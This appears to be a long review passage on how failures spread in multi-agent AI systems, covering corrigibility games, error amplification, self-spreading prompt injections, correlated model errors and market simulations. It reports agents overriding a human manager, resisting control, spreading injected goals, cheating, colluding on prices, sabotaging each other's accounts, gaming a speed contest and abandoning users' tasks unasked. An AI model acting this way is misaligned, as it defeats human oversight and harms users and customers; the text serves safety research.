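Researchers call an AI agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even when each agent is corrigible on its own.

The starting point is an older model with one agent and one human. The agent can act at once, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. It doesn't know how much good or harm its action would do, but the human does and will usually stop a harmful action, which gives the agent a reason to wait. But the human sometimes makes mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough does better by acting at once. If the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits only when μ is between −σ²/(2b) and σ²/(2b), where b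 measures how error-prone the human is. When σ and b are both 1, the limits are −0.5 and 0.5.

Agrawal and colleagues then consider a firm with two advertising campaigns, an agent in charge of each, and one marketing manager who can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Both agents want what is best for the firm and disagree only about what that is. The table gives the payoff that each agent expects, with agent 1's first:

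| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If either agent has scrapped its campaign, the other does best by asking the manager (0.49 against 0.48 for agent 1), so each agent passes the test for corrigibility when alone. But if both intend to ask, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching instead. Agent 2 then gets 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from asking, so it launches too. The only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises is that both override the manager. If an agent asks, the manager might run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to do harm. Launching prevents this.

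This cannot happen when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Agrawal and colleagues proved that a group of any size is then corrigible exactly when each of its members is. They call this guarantee "knife-edge" because a small departure from simple addition can break it. For example, if acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, an agent with an estimate of 0.40 behaves as though its estimate were 0.55, which is over the limit.

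But that agent and the advertising agents were already close to the limit. An agent with an estimate of zero would stop waiting only if its bonus exceeded 0.5. So the theorem shows that testing agents one at a time cannot guarantee a corrigible group, but it doesn't show that most groups of corrigible agents would resist control. It also assumes that agents choose simultaneously, cannot talk to each other and never revise their beliefs. Communication might let them agree to wait, or give them a new way to mislead each other.

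An earlier version of the paper used a different example, in which two countries' AI systems respond to a threat to undersea cables. Agrawal and colleagues gave each side a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. A side that acts while the other waits gets 4, so it has no reason to act first if it trusts the other to wait. Such trust would not help the two advertising agents, since agent 1 gains by launching even when it knows that agent 2 will ask.

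### What the models leave out

Most of these models hold the links and probabilities fixed while a failure spreads. Gai and Kapadia justified this for banks by arguing that a crisis moves too fast for banks to change their behaviour. AI agents can change their behaviour as quickly as a fault spreads. They might start checking their inputs after the first error, which would lower q, or copy each other's shortcuts, which would raise it.

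Agents can also warn each other. In the branching example with q at 0.30, 40% of faults grow without limit. If warnings halve q after the second round of failures, R drops from 1.2 to 0.6, and the average cascade ends after about six failures. But other agents may accept a warning without checking it. If a false alarm makes every agent that hears it stop work and pass it on, the warning system has its own branching ratio, which its designers wanted to be high so that real warnings would spread.

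Researchers have begun to measure how agents respond to errors instead of assuming a value for q. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) combines the measured responses of single agents into a prediction for the whole team, and its experiments support using the method to compare how strongly errors spread in different teams. The method still requires a map of what each agent passes to which others.

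Nobody has a full map of which agents affect each other through shared files, websites and prices, and the results are sensitive to missing links. Suppose an owner counts four links per agent and measures q, the chance that a failure spreads across a link, at 0.20. R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes, is then 0.8, and the owner concludes that the average fault will cause five failures in all. If each agent also affects two others through a shared log that nobody counted, R is actually 1.2, and about 37% of single faults will grow until they run out of agents.

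## Experiments on errors and behaviour passing from agent to agent

Most of the examples above used an invented value for q, the chance that a failure crosses a link. Researchers can estimate something like q by giving one agent a false report or a strange goal and seeing how the other agents respond. They can also give a team of agents an ordinary job and search its logs for mistakes that one agent made and another accepted.

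### Errors in working teams

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 1,600 logs from teams of AI agents built with seven popular software frameworks, and sorts their failures into 14 types. These fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and missing or weak checks on the result.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies these categories to agents that estimate probabilities and describes two such failures. In one, the agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In the other, the agents worked in sequence, and later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence.

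Cemri and colleagues also found that an extra checking step raised the success rate by 15.6% and that clearer roles raised it by 9.4%. But they classified failures without measuring how far each one spread, and a badly designed system can fail even if its agents pass nothing harmful to each other.

Testing whether a team makes errors worse requires comparing it with a single agent doing the same job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The tasks included financial analysis, web research and crafting objects in Minecraft. Most teams had three working agents, and each team shared roughly the same reasoning budget as a single agent, so it couldn't do better just by reasoning more.

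They compared four team structures. In an independent team, the agents work apart and a final step merges their answers. In a debate team, they discuss the problem over several rounds. An orchestrated team has a lead agent that assigns the work and checks it, and a hybrid team adds direct links between the workers. The middle row of this table follows from the success rates:

| | Single agent | Independent | Debate | Orchestrated | Hybrid |
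| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Failure rate relative to a single agent | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Published "error amplification" | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The last two rows look as if they came from different experiments. The paper's methods section defines error amplification as a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, which is the middle row. The published 17.2 cannot be that ratio, because a single agent failed 53% of the time and even a team that failed every task would score only 1.9.

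Kim and colleagues call the larger figures "trace-level". They derived them from the tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) in the agents' logs, and used one value per structure for all six sets of tasks. These figures therefore don't measure how many tasks failed, and 17.2 is about 15 times the actual ratio of failed tasks.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives another way to check. Suppose a job has several parts, each done by a different agent, and fails if any part is wrong. If each agent makes a mistake 10% of the time, independently of the others, a three-part job fails 27% of the time, or 2.7 times as often as one agent. This ratio cannot exceed the number of agents. A ratio of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents, but the largest teams Kim and colleagues tested had nine.

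The 17.2 figure also comes from the only structure in which the agents have no links to each other. Their mistakes get into the merged answer because nobody checks them, but this isn't a cascade, since no agent misleads another. When Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification had no significant effect on success by itself, although it did in combination with how well a single agent could do the task.

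Their data do support the more modest claim that checking reduces errors. Teams whose agents reviewed each other's work, or had a lead agent review it, made on average 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while teams whose agents worked independently made 4.6% more. Lead agents were especially good at catching omissions. Agents failed to use something already established in 8.3% of cases in teams with a lead agent, compared with 24.1% in independent teams.

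The best sign of errors passing between agents comes from the hybrid teams. Accumulated mistakes in rounding and unit conversion affected 26.4% of cases in hybrid teams, compared with 18.3% in orchestrated teams. The hybrid rate was also higher than a single agent's. Coordination failures, such as misread messages, were more common in hybrid teams too, at 12.4% compared with 1.8%. Both kinds of team had a lead agent, so the extra links between workers in the hybrid teams seem to have done more harm than good.

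Checking also adds turns. An orchestrated team took about 28 turns where a single agent took seven, which may be why fewer factual errors did not lead to more finished tasks. The extra turns were worthwhile in financial analysis, where agents could study revenue, costs and the market separately, and orchestrated teams did 81% better than a single agent. In Minecraft, they did 50% worse because of wasted effort, not spreading errors. Each crafting step changes the materials available for the next, so there was little work to divide. To make one kind of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted it. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, and the first two had nothing useful to do.

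Kim and colleagues' strongest finding was that adding agents tends to stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. Their main experiments used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and today's models exceed that success rate on many more tasks.

### Whom an agent believes

A checker is useful only if it can tell which reports to trust. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two tests of this ability, which point to opposite conclusions.

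In the lying-scout test, a listener agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it cannot see. Four scripted scouts each report on part of that world, and one of them lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decision. Nobody warns the listener, but the scouts' areas overlap, so a false report will eventually contradict an honest one.

Anthropic compared its models with two simple rules. One averages every report, and the other drops a scout once two others have contradicted it. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy on the route decisions fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for the more capable Mythos 5. Newer models generally did better.

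The other test, called a hidden profile, comes from research on human groups. Four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then vote. The facts they all know favour the wrong option, but each agent also knows facts that the others don't, and these should decide the choice. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

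Most of the models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The shared facts pointed to the wrong answer, and discussion failed to correct it. According to Anthropic, human groups have the same trouble: people either never mention what only they know, or stop pressing the point once the others agree.

More suspicion would help on the first test and hurt on the second. Suppose four agents at the camping shop are choosing between two tent suppliers. All four know that supplier A is cheaper and delivers sooner, but only one has read that A's tents failed a fire test. If the agents believed only what two sources confirm, a lying scout could not mislead them, since nobody would confirm its lies, but they would also ignore the fire test and order from A. If they believed everything, they would learn about the fire test but also believe the scout's lies.

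An agent could tell the two cases apart by checking whether facts conflict. The lying scout contradicts other scouts about the same stretch of road. In the fire test, the new information contradicts the conclusion the other agents drew but none of the facts they hold. An agent that looks for conflicting facts, and gives little weight to how many colleagues prefer supplier A, could pass both tests, though it would still believe a liar about anything that nobody else can see. Mythos 5 did well on both, so better judgement can help with this problem even though a general change in suspicion cannot.

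Anthropic points out that people don't rely on judgement alone. Courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and sellers with bad reputations lose business. Most agents have no reputation and no colleagues who remember them.

In a cascade, credulity lets the first error through, and deference to the group then silences the agent that notices it. That agent is in much the same position as the one that read about the fire test. Neither of Anthropic's tests followed an error further, because the listener had nobody to pass a lie on to and each hidden-profile group made only one choice.

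### Goals and habits that agents pass on

Agents can also pass on goals, and researchers have followed this spread over several steps. Anderson traces this work back at least to Lee and Tiwari (2024), who studied self-perpetuating prompt injections. A prompt injection is text that an agent should only read but obeys as an instruction. A self-perpetuating one also gets the agent to pass the text on, like a computer worm.

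Some early attacks of this kind spread because the agents' shared memory stored incoming text word for word. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could also persuade each other in ordinary conversation. In their first experiment, six agents worked on a shared software project for 30 turns each. The researchers gave one agent a belief and a drive to spread it, and allowed it only to send messages. They counted another agent as converted only if the memory file it left behind clearly argued for the belief.

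Harmless beliefs spread in almost every model tested. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that were supposed to be programming took up the cause of whales, wrote code to translate whale calls and made plans to contact researchers. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Converted Gemini agents often discussed how to convert or "purge" the other agents. They seldom did anything dangerous, though in one of 20 trials an agent tried to reach the cloud service that hosted the experiment.

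Another model had rewritten the starting instructions in these trials over many rounds, keeping the versions that spread best, so they were far from typical. They still spread poorly when the first agent could reach only one other agent, because that agent seldom converted any others.

The second experiment studied this kind of onward spread. An agent met one new agent at a time, and the researchers wiped its conversation after each meeting so that only its files remained. Over up to ten meetings, many beliefs changed as in a game of telephone. One message about American dominance became a note about how agents depend on the Linux systems they run on.

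Requests to perform a specific action, such as creating a file with an advertisement in it, lasted better, because agents tended to copy the text exactly. The first agent passed its request on in 61% of meetings. After that, the rate depended on where the newly converted agent had stored the text:

| Where the agent stored the text | Share of converted agents | Meetings in which it converted the next agent |
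| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own standing instructions | 88% | 55% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% |

The weighted average is about 50%. At that rate, the request keeps spreading if each converted agent meets more than two new ones, which makes the branching ratio greater than 1. The table also suggests stopping agents from editing their own standing instructions as a precaution.

Adding a paragraph to an agent's instructions to warn it about self-spreading ideas was simpler and worked even better. When Papadopoulos and colleagues did this, the requests stopped spreading, even after they tried to evolve new messages to get past the warning. In many cases the warned agent talked the other one out of its belief. Agents with a job to do also spread the requests less, mainly because they got distracted and forgot.

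Choosing a more capable model is a less dependable defence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every request, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to convert as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited for now. Anderson takes their results to show that the risk is easy to mitigate.

How far that conclusion extends depends on whether agents can recognise what is spreading. The warning worked on messages that openly asked to be passed on. Weckbecker and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested a bias that is much harder to notice. A language model can pick up a preference from text that has no apparent connection with it. They used such text to bias one agent, then had six agents talk in a line, in one direction or in both. The bias weakened along the line but remained detectable throughout, although the first agent never mentioned it.

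An agent cannot refuse a message that looks innocent, and Anderson expects such associations to be much harder to filter or monitor. But the bias weakens as it passes from agent to agent, which limits the damage. If it kept 70% of its strength at each step, the sixth agent would have only 17% of the original bias. The requests in Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains were easy to spot but didn't fade.

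Other defences have performed worse than the warning. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) examines goals that an agent leaves in its notes for later agents. Every leading model tested left such goals in some runs. This still happened in 18% of runs when the first agent had only bad values, with no explicit goal and no instruction to spread them. Some goals survived 100 unrelated sessions, and some passed to more capable successors. When a Claude Opus model audited the notes, the rate of spread fell from 71% to 34%. Removing the memory altogether still left a rate of 11%, because some agents left their goals in ordinary files instead. Whether spread is "easy to mitigate" therefore depends on the defence. These results are compatible with those of Papadopoulos and colleagues, who warned the receiving agent instead of inspecting what it received.

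In these experiments, researchers gave the first agent its bias or goal, but in a Google DeepMind study described by the newsletter Import AI (2026), the bad behaviour arose while the agents worked. The company set 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to solve mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, and the cheating suddenly spread through the group. Other agents tried to stop it but lacked the tools. Because all 100 ran on the same model, it is hard to tell how many copied the cheating and how many would have cheated anyway.

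Comparing a group of agents with the same model working alone helps to separate the effects of copying from those of the model's own character. According to Anderson's summary, Shen and colleagues found that organisations of AI agents often behave more unethically than the underlying model does as a single agent. The model's character therefore can't be the whole explanation. Copying might account for the difference, but so might the division of labour, if no agent sees enough of the job to recognise the harm.

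### From six agents to an open network

Small experiments are good at showing cause. If two groups differ only in whether they received a one-paragraph warning, and the requests spread in only one group, the warning caused the difference. Such experiments are much worse at predicting how often or how far failures would spread outside the lab.

Small teams are one reason the branching ratio is hard to estimate. In a team of six where the first agent can message everyone, that agent can convert the other five by itself. The result would look the same whether those five would have gone on to convert many more agents or none. The chains of meetings are more informative, but each meeting involves only two agents, so they can't show whether an agent resists or follows a majority.

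*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) analyses only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. This is a sensible way to study how errors persist, but such a sample can't show how often agents catch errors.

Some laboratory conditions probably exaggerate the danger. Papadopoulos and colleagues bred their messages to spread, and many of the agents that received them had nothing else to do. The same method failed in a copy the researchers built of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where unrelated posts diluted the message and the agents were more distrustful of what they read. They got moderate spread, on one model, only by combining the message with conventional malware. On the real Moltbook, which had tens of thousands of agents at its peak, they found several attempts to start a self-spreading message but no sign that any had been very successful.

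Other features of these experiments may hide how easily ideas spread between agents. Anderson suggests that the ideas most likely to catch on among real agents may be hard to produce in a simulation. An experimenter can breed messages for only a limited number of rounds, whereas agents on an open network would keep trying new ones for as long as the network ran.

Rare events are the hardest to rule out. If one contact in 10,000 passed on a serious failure, an experiment with 400 independent contacts would have only a 4% chance of including even one such case. A network with a million contacts a day would have about 100 a day.

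## Experiments on agents that share a model or a workspace

Agents can also fail together without passing anything to each other. To apply the beta-factor model to these failures, researchers need to estimate how much of the agents' failure probability is shared. They can approximate this by giving many AI models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers.

### How often models make the same mistake

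Models have correlated errors if they go wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a different group from the one that compared team structures, took only the questions that two models both got wrong. They then counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer. (Two good models agree on most questions simply because they are right, so their overall agreement reveals little.)

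Stanford's Helm leaderboard had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. When two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Some of the agreement on wrong answers comes from the questions. Models that don't know an answer are likely to pick a tempting wrong option, so even unrelated models would match more often than random guessers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and gives tempting options as a frequent reason.

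Tempting options don't explain why some pairs of models match more than others. Kim and colleagues' regressions imply these rates, where "accurate" means one standard deviation above average:

| Pair of models | Matching wrong answers, Helm | Matching wrong answers, Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different companies, average accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Same company, average accuracy | 62% | 46% |
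| Different companies, both accurate | 74% | 45% |

On HELM, which includes commercial models, accuracy mattered far more than whether the models came from the same company. Among the open models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, the two factors mattered about equally.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also takes account of each model's confidence. It starts with the probability that two models give the same answer, if each picks answers with the probabilities it assigns to them. It then subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the most that could have been left over:

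(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they answered independently, both would be right 64% of the time and they would share a wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on 65.3% of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, the score is (80 − 65.3)/(100 − 65.3), or 0.42. A score of 0 would mean they agreed no more than independent models do.

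Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. These models are now old, and the questions were all multiple choice.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*) found the same pattern in trading decisions made by seven newer models. They removed the part of each decision that responded to a gap between a share's price and its true value. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated between pairs of more capable models, and sharing a provider made no significant difference.

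### Why a second opinion is worth less

Suppose the camping shop uses two models to check invoices, and each wrongly accepts 10% of the false ones. If their errors were independent, only 1% of false invoices would pass both checks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

Share that passes both checks = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

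Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In one set of tests on 15 models, ρ averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. With these values, 4.2% of the shop's false invoices would pass two related models and 3.3% would pass two unrelated ones. Halving both error rates would help more than switching to unrelated models, since only 2.0% would then pass two related ones.

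The measured benefit of mixing families was smaller still. Both models in a pair accepted a false claim in 9.8% of cases when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second method of reading the models' internal judgements, mixing families slightly raised the rate. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) also warns against relying on family diversity, because the errors of models with a common training lineage were no more correlated than those of other models.

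Voting loses value for the same reason. Guneet Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about this many independent votes:

k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. The same measure gave 5.8 for human annotators, so the difficulty of the questions probably does not fully explain the models' low figure. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

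A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it.

Pairwise correlations can also understate how often all the models in a group fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the mathematics problems. That is more than twice the rate the pairwise correlations predicted, although it rests on only 17 problems.

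Models that judge other models also approve of mistakes they would make themselves. In a study by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model scored 41%. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

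Correlated errors can affect people through unconnected firms. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the 20% doesn't measure error alone. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, the people who got jobs liked them better when all the firms shared a single model, because favoured applicants could choose between several offers.

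### Agents that make the same choice

Anthropic's August 2026 study shows that agents built on one model converge even when they could do almost anything, and not only on multiple-choice tests, which leave little room for variety. In an early version of an experiment on building a computer game, 30 agents started at the same time. Each needed a branch, a separate copy of the code to work on, and 18 named theirs "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

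When Anthropic asked agents to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (which draws realistic light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

A duplicate branch name wastes a few minutes, but the same tendency does more harm when agents compete for a scarce resource. Anthropic gave agents jobs to run on a system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

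It is unclear how much of this came from sharing a model. Any agent gains by asking more often than the others, so a mixture of models might have flooded the queue too. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that language-model agents competing for limited capacity coordinated no better than simple baselines. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, though this depends on the agents being willing to cooperate. Spare capacity may be more dependable. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that, in tests with seven very small models, overload fell to almost nothing when the resource was abundant.

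Agents can also coordinate too well. In a pricing game run by Anthropic, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them 10 wholesale, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When they had no direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. No system broke down, but customers would have lost the benefit of competition.

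Agents again settled on one strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players do best overall by cooperating but each is tempted to defect. This time they all defected at once, which lowered their own rewards. Similar agents can therefore converge on either cooperation or defection.

### Agents that work on the same code

Sharing a workspace causes problems even when agents have the same goal. In the later game-building runs, Anthropic had up to 80 agents work on shared code for 12 hours. Sonnet 4.6 agents submitted 876 changes but merged few of them into the finished program, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

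Anthropic also tested agents whose instructions could not all be carried out, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. It gave three copies of one model four hours to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language, and did not tell them about each other. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Some disguised their own programs as another agent's.

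Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them into four outcomes. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The rest never settled. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, whereas 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many successful episodes, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide.

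The 98% figure makes the truces look more reassuring than they are. Mythos agents sometimes locked the others out before making peace, which on a real system could do damage before the truce. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a speed contest between the languages. The agent writing in Rust looked for tests that would seem fair but favour Rust, and the losing agents then gave up their users' tasks without asking the users.

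A human owner could have prevented the conflict by giving the three agents compatible instructions. Better judgement in the agents is a second safeguard, and it matters most when different people give the instructions and none of them knows what all the agents have been told.

### When AI agents manage people's savings

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Saurabh Kohli, 2026) simulates how AI agents that behave similarly could affect a stock market. (This is not the Kohli who studied judges.) Each simulated client has an agent that forms opinions about 20 stocks, checks the client's risk every day and trades. The stocks' underlying returns come from 8,312 days of real data from 1990 to 2022.

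Kohli first calculated how many independent investors the agents' opinions are worth. For a very large number of clients, the answer is

1 / [(1−h)(ρ + (1−ρ)H)]

H, the sum of the providers' squared market shares, measures how concentrated the providers are. It was 0.66 in September 2026, when one chatbot had 80.5% of worldwide use. The correlation between different providers' models, ρ, is 0.48, based on Ross and colleagues' seven models. The share of an agent's opinion that comes from its client's own circumstances, h, is 0.4. These values give a result of about 2.0, so millions of clients would have opinions only as varied as those of two independent investors. Kohli calls this limit the monoculture floor. Even with an unlimited number of equally sized providers, the figure would be only 3.5.

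The input h is the least certain because Kohli assumed its value but took the other two from measurements. If h were 0.8, the agents would be equivalent to about six independent investors.

Concentration mattered most when a single provider went wrong. Kohli made one provider's agents too pessimistic for five days and measured how far the whole market fell as a result:

| Share of agents using the affected provider | Fall in the market |
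| --- | --- |
| 80% | 1.05% |
| 40% | 0.67% |
| 10% | 0.19% |

If the same false news misled every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3%, however many providers there were. Kohli also argues that concentrated opinions make agents crowd into and out of the same stocks. But in the simulation, moving to ten equal providers reduced this crowding by only 1% to 5%, while tailoring advice more closely to each client reduced it by 10% to 15%.

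Concentration made almost no difference to extreme market-wide losses, which Kohli measured as the fall that the agents' own trading caused in the worst 1% of five-day periods. In the simulation, an agent that likes one stock usually sells another to buy it, so shared opinions mostly move money between stocks. The large falls came from automatic safety rules. Half the agents sold when prices became more volatile, and 30% halved their holdings after a 15% loss. Because the agents all saw the same volatility, many sold together, which pushed prices down and could trigger more selling.

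The remedies that worked therefore changed the rules and the trading, not the models:

| Change | Effect on extreme losses |
| --- | --- |
| Ten equal providers | No measurable change |
| Much more personal advice | 6% larger |
| Strong random noise in each agent's opinions | 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A cap on the agents' trading on heavy days | 35% smaller |
| Different safety thresholds for different clients | 52% smaller |
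| Spread trades, cap and different thresholds together | 63% smaller |

Combining the remedies had no measurable cost to clients. Kohli also replayed past crashes and found that the danger was greatest in fast ones. In the 2020 replay, agents managing 10% of the market made the fall 8.6 percentage points deeper, and the combined remedies reduced this to 2.5 points. In the 2008 replay, the agents slightly raised the market's lowest point because they had sold early and begun to buy back.

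Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue mathematically that adding agents does not reduce the risk from a model they all share. Kohli's simulation is compatible with this but suggests that shared rules matter more than shared models for market-wide selling. That conclusion depends on the assumption that opinions mostly favour one stock over another. If models shared a mistaken pessimism about the whole market, as in the test with one pessimistic provider, concentration would matter again.

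The simulated agents also follow fixed rules and are not language models. Ross and colleagues used language models in a simpler market with one share. When the information was accurate, adding AI traders brought the price closer to the share's true value. The researchers then told every trader, through market commentary, that the share was worth 25% to 30% less than it appeared. With only AI traders in the market, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with traders who bought and sold at random.

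### Whether varied agents would behave differently

Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than those in its tests, because they will have different histories and not all of them will run on Claude. Context can make agents behave differently even when they share a model. When Anthropic gave 45 agents the same model and instructions to search for software flaws, they specialised in different kinds of flaw as they worked. In *Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?* (2026), ten simulated concertgoers posted the phrase "orbits assemble" at the same moment, and giving each a persona stopped such duplicates.

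Kazinnik (2026), in a research bulletin for the European Central Bank, describes simulated investors who could withdraw their money from a fund early. Investors based on language models were less prone to runs than those based on simpler learning algorithms, but their behaviour was varied and unpredictable. *Ex Machina*, a working paper on the same kind of simulation, attributes the language models' weaker coordination to differences in their beliefs.

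Personas can also hide how similar agents are. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compares two characters built on one model. When asked how to give honest feedback on a friend's weak novel, they sounded unmistakably different but gave much the same advice.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), fifty agents running on a small GPT model chose each day between two identical roads. The journey took 60 minutes if they split evenly and almost 100 if they all took the same road. When a daily message named the road that had been emptier the day before, the average journey took 64 minutes. When the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers might switch to that road, about 96% of the agents took the other one, and the average rose to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have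 saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but few did, even after 100 rounds.

Giving the warning to only some of the agents broke the pattern. The average journey was shortest when 12 of the 50 agents got the warning and the others got the previous day's travel times, so agents with the same model did better when they had different information. Using models from other companies helped less. Claude and Gemini agents also moved away from the emptier road when warned, but did not all settle on the other one. Groups of people stayed close to an even split between the roads. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided, and their journeys averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

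Variety therefore makes everyday conformity less likely than Anthropic's tests suggest. It offers less protection in an emergency, when agents with different histories may all receive the same alarm or see the same fall in prices. Kohli's varied thresholds help here because they make agents respond differently to the same signal, even if every agent runs on the same model.

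## Cascades observed in deployed automated systems

In Kohli's simulated market, automatic safety rules caused most of the damage because so many of them triggered sales at once. Something similar happened in the real US market on 6 May 2010, when prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Regulators and companies have described that crash and several later automation failures in enough detail to show what started each one, how it spread and what stopped it.

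### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The fund's selling program targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

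High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds, bought many of the first contracts. They keep their holdings small, so they soon began to resell, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. For example, a 9% target means selling 900 contracts in a minute when 10,000 change hands. If traders resell the same contracts to each other until the volume reaches 30,000, the target rises to 2,700 without any new buyers.

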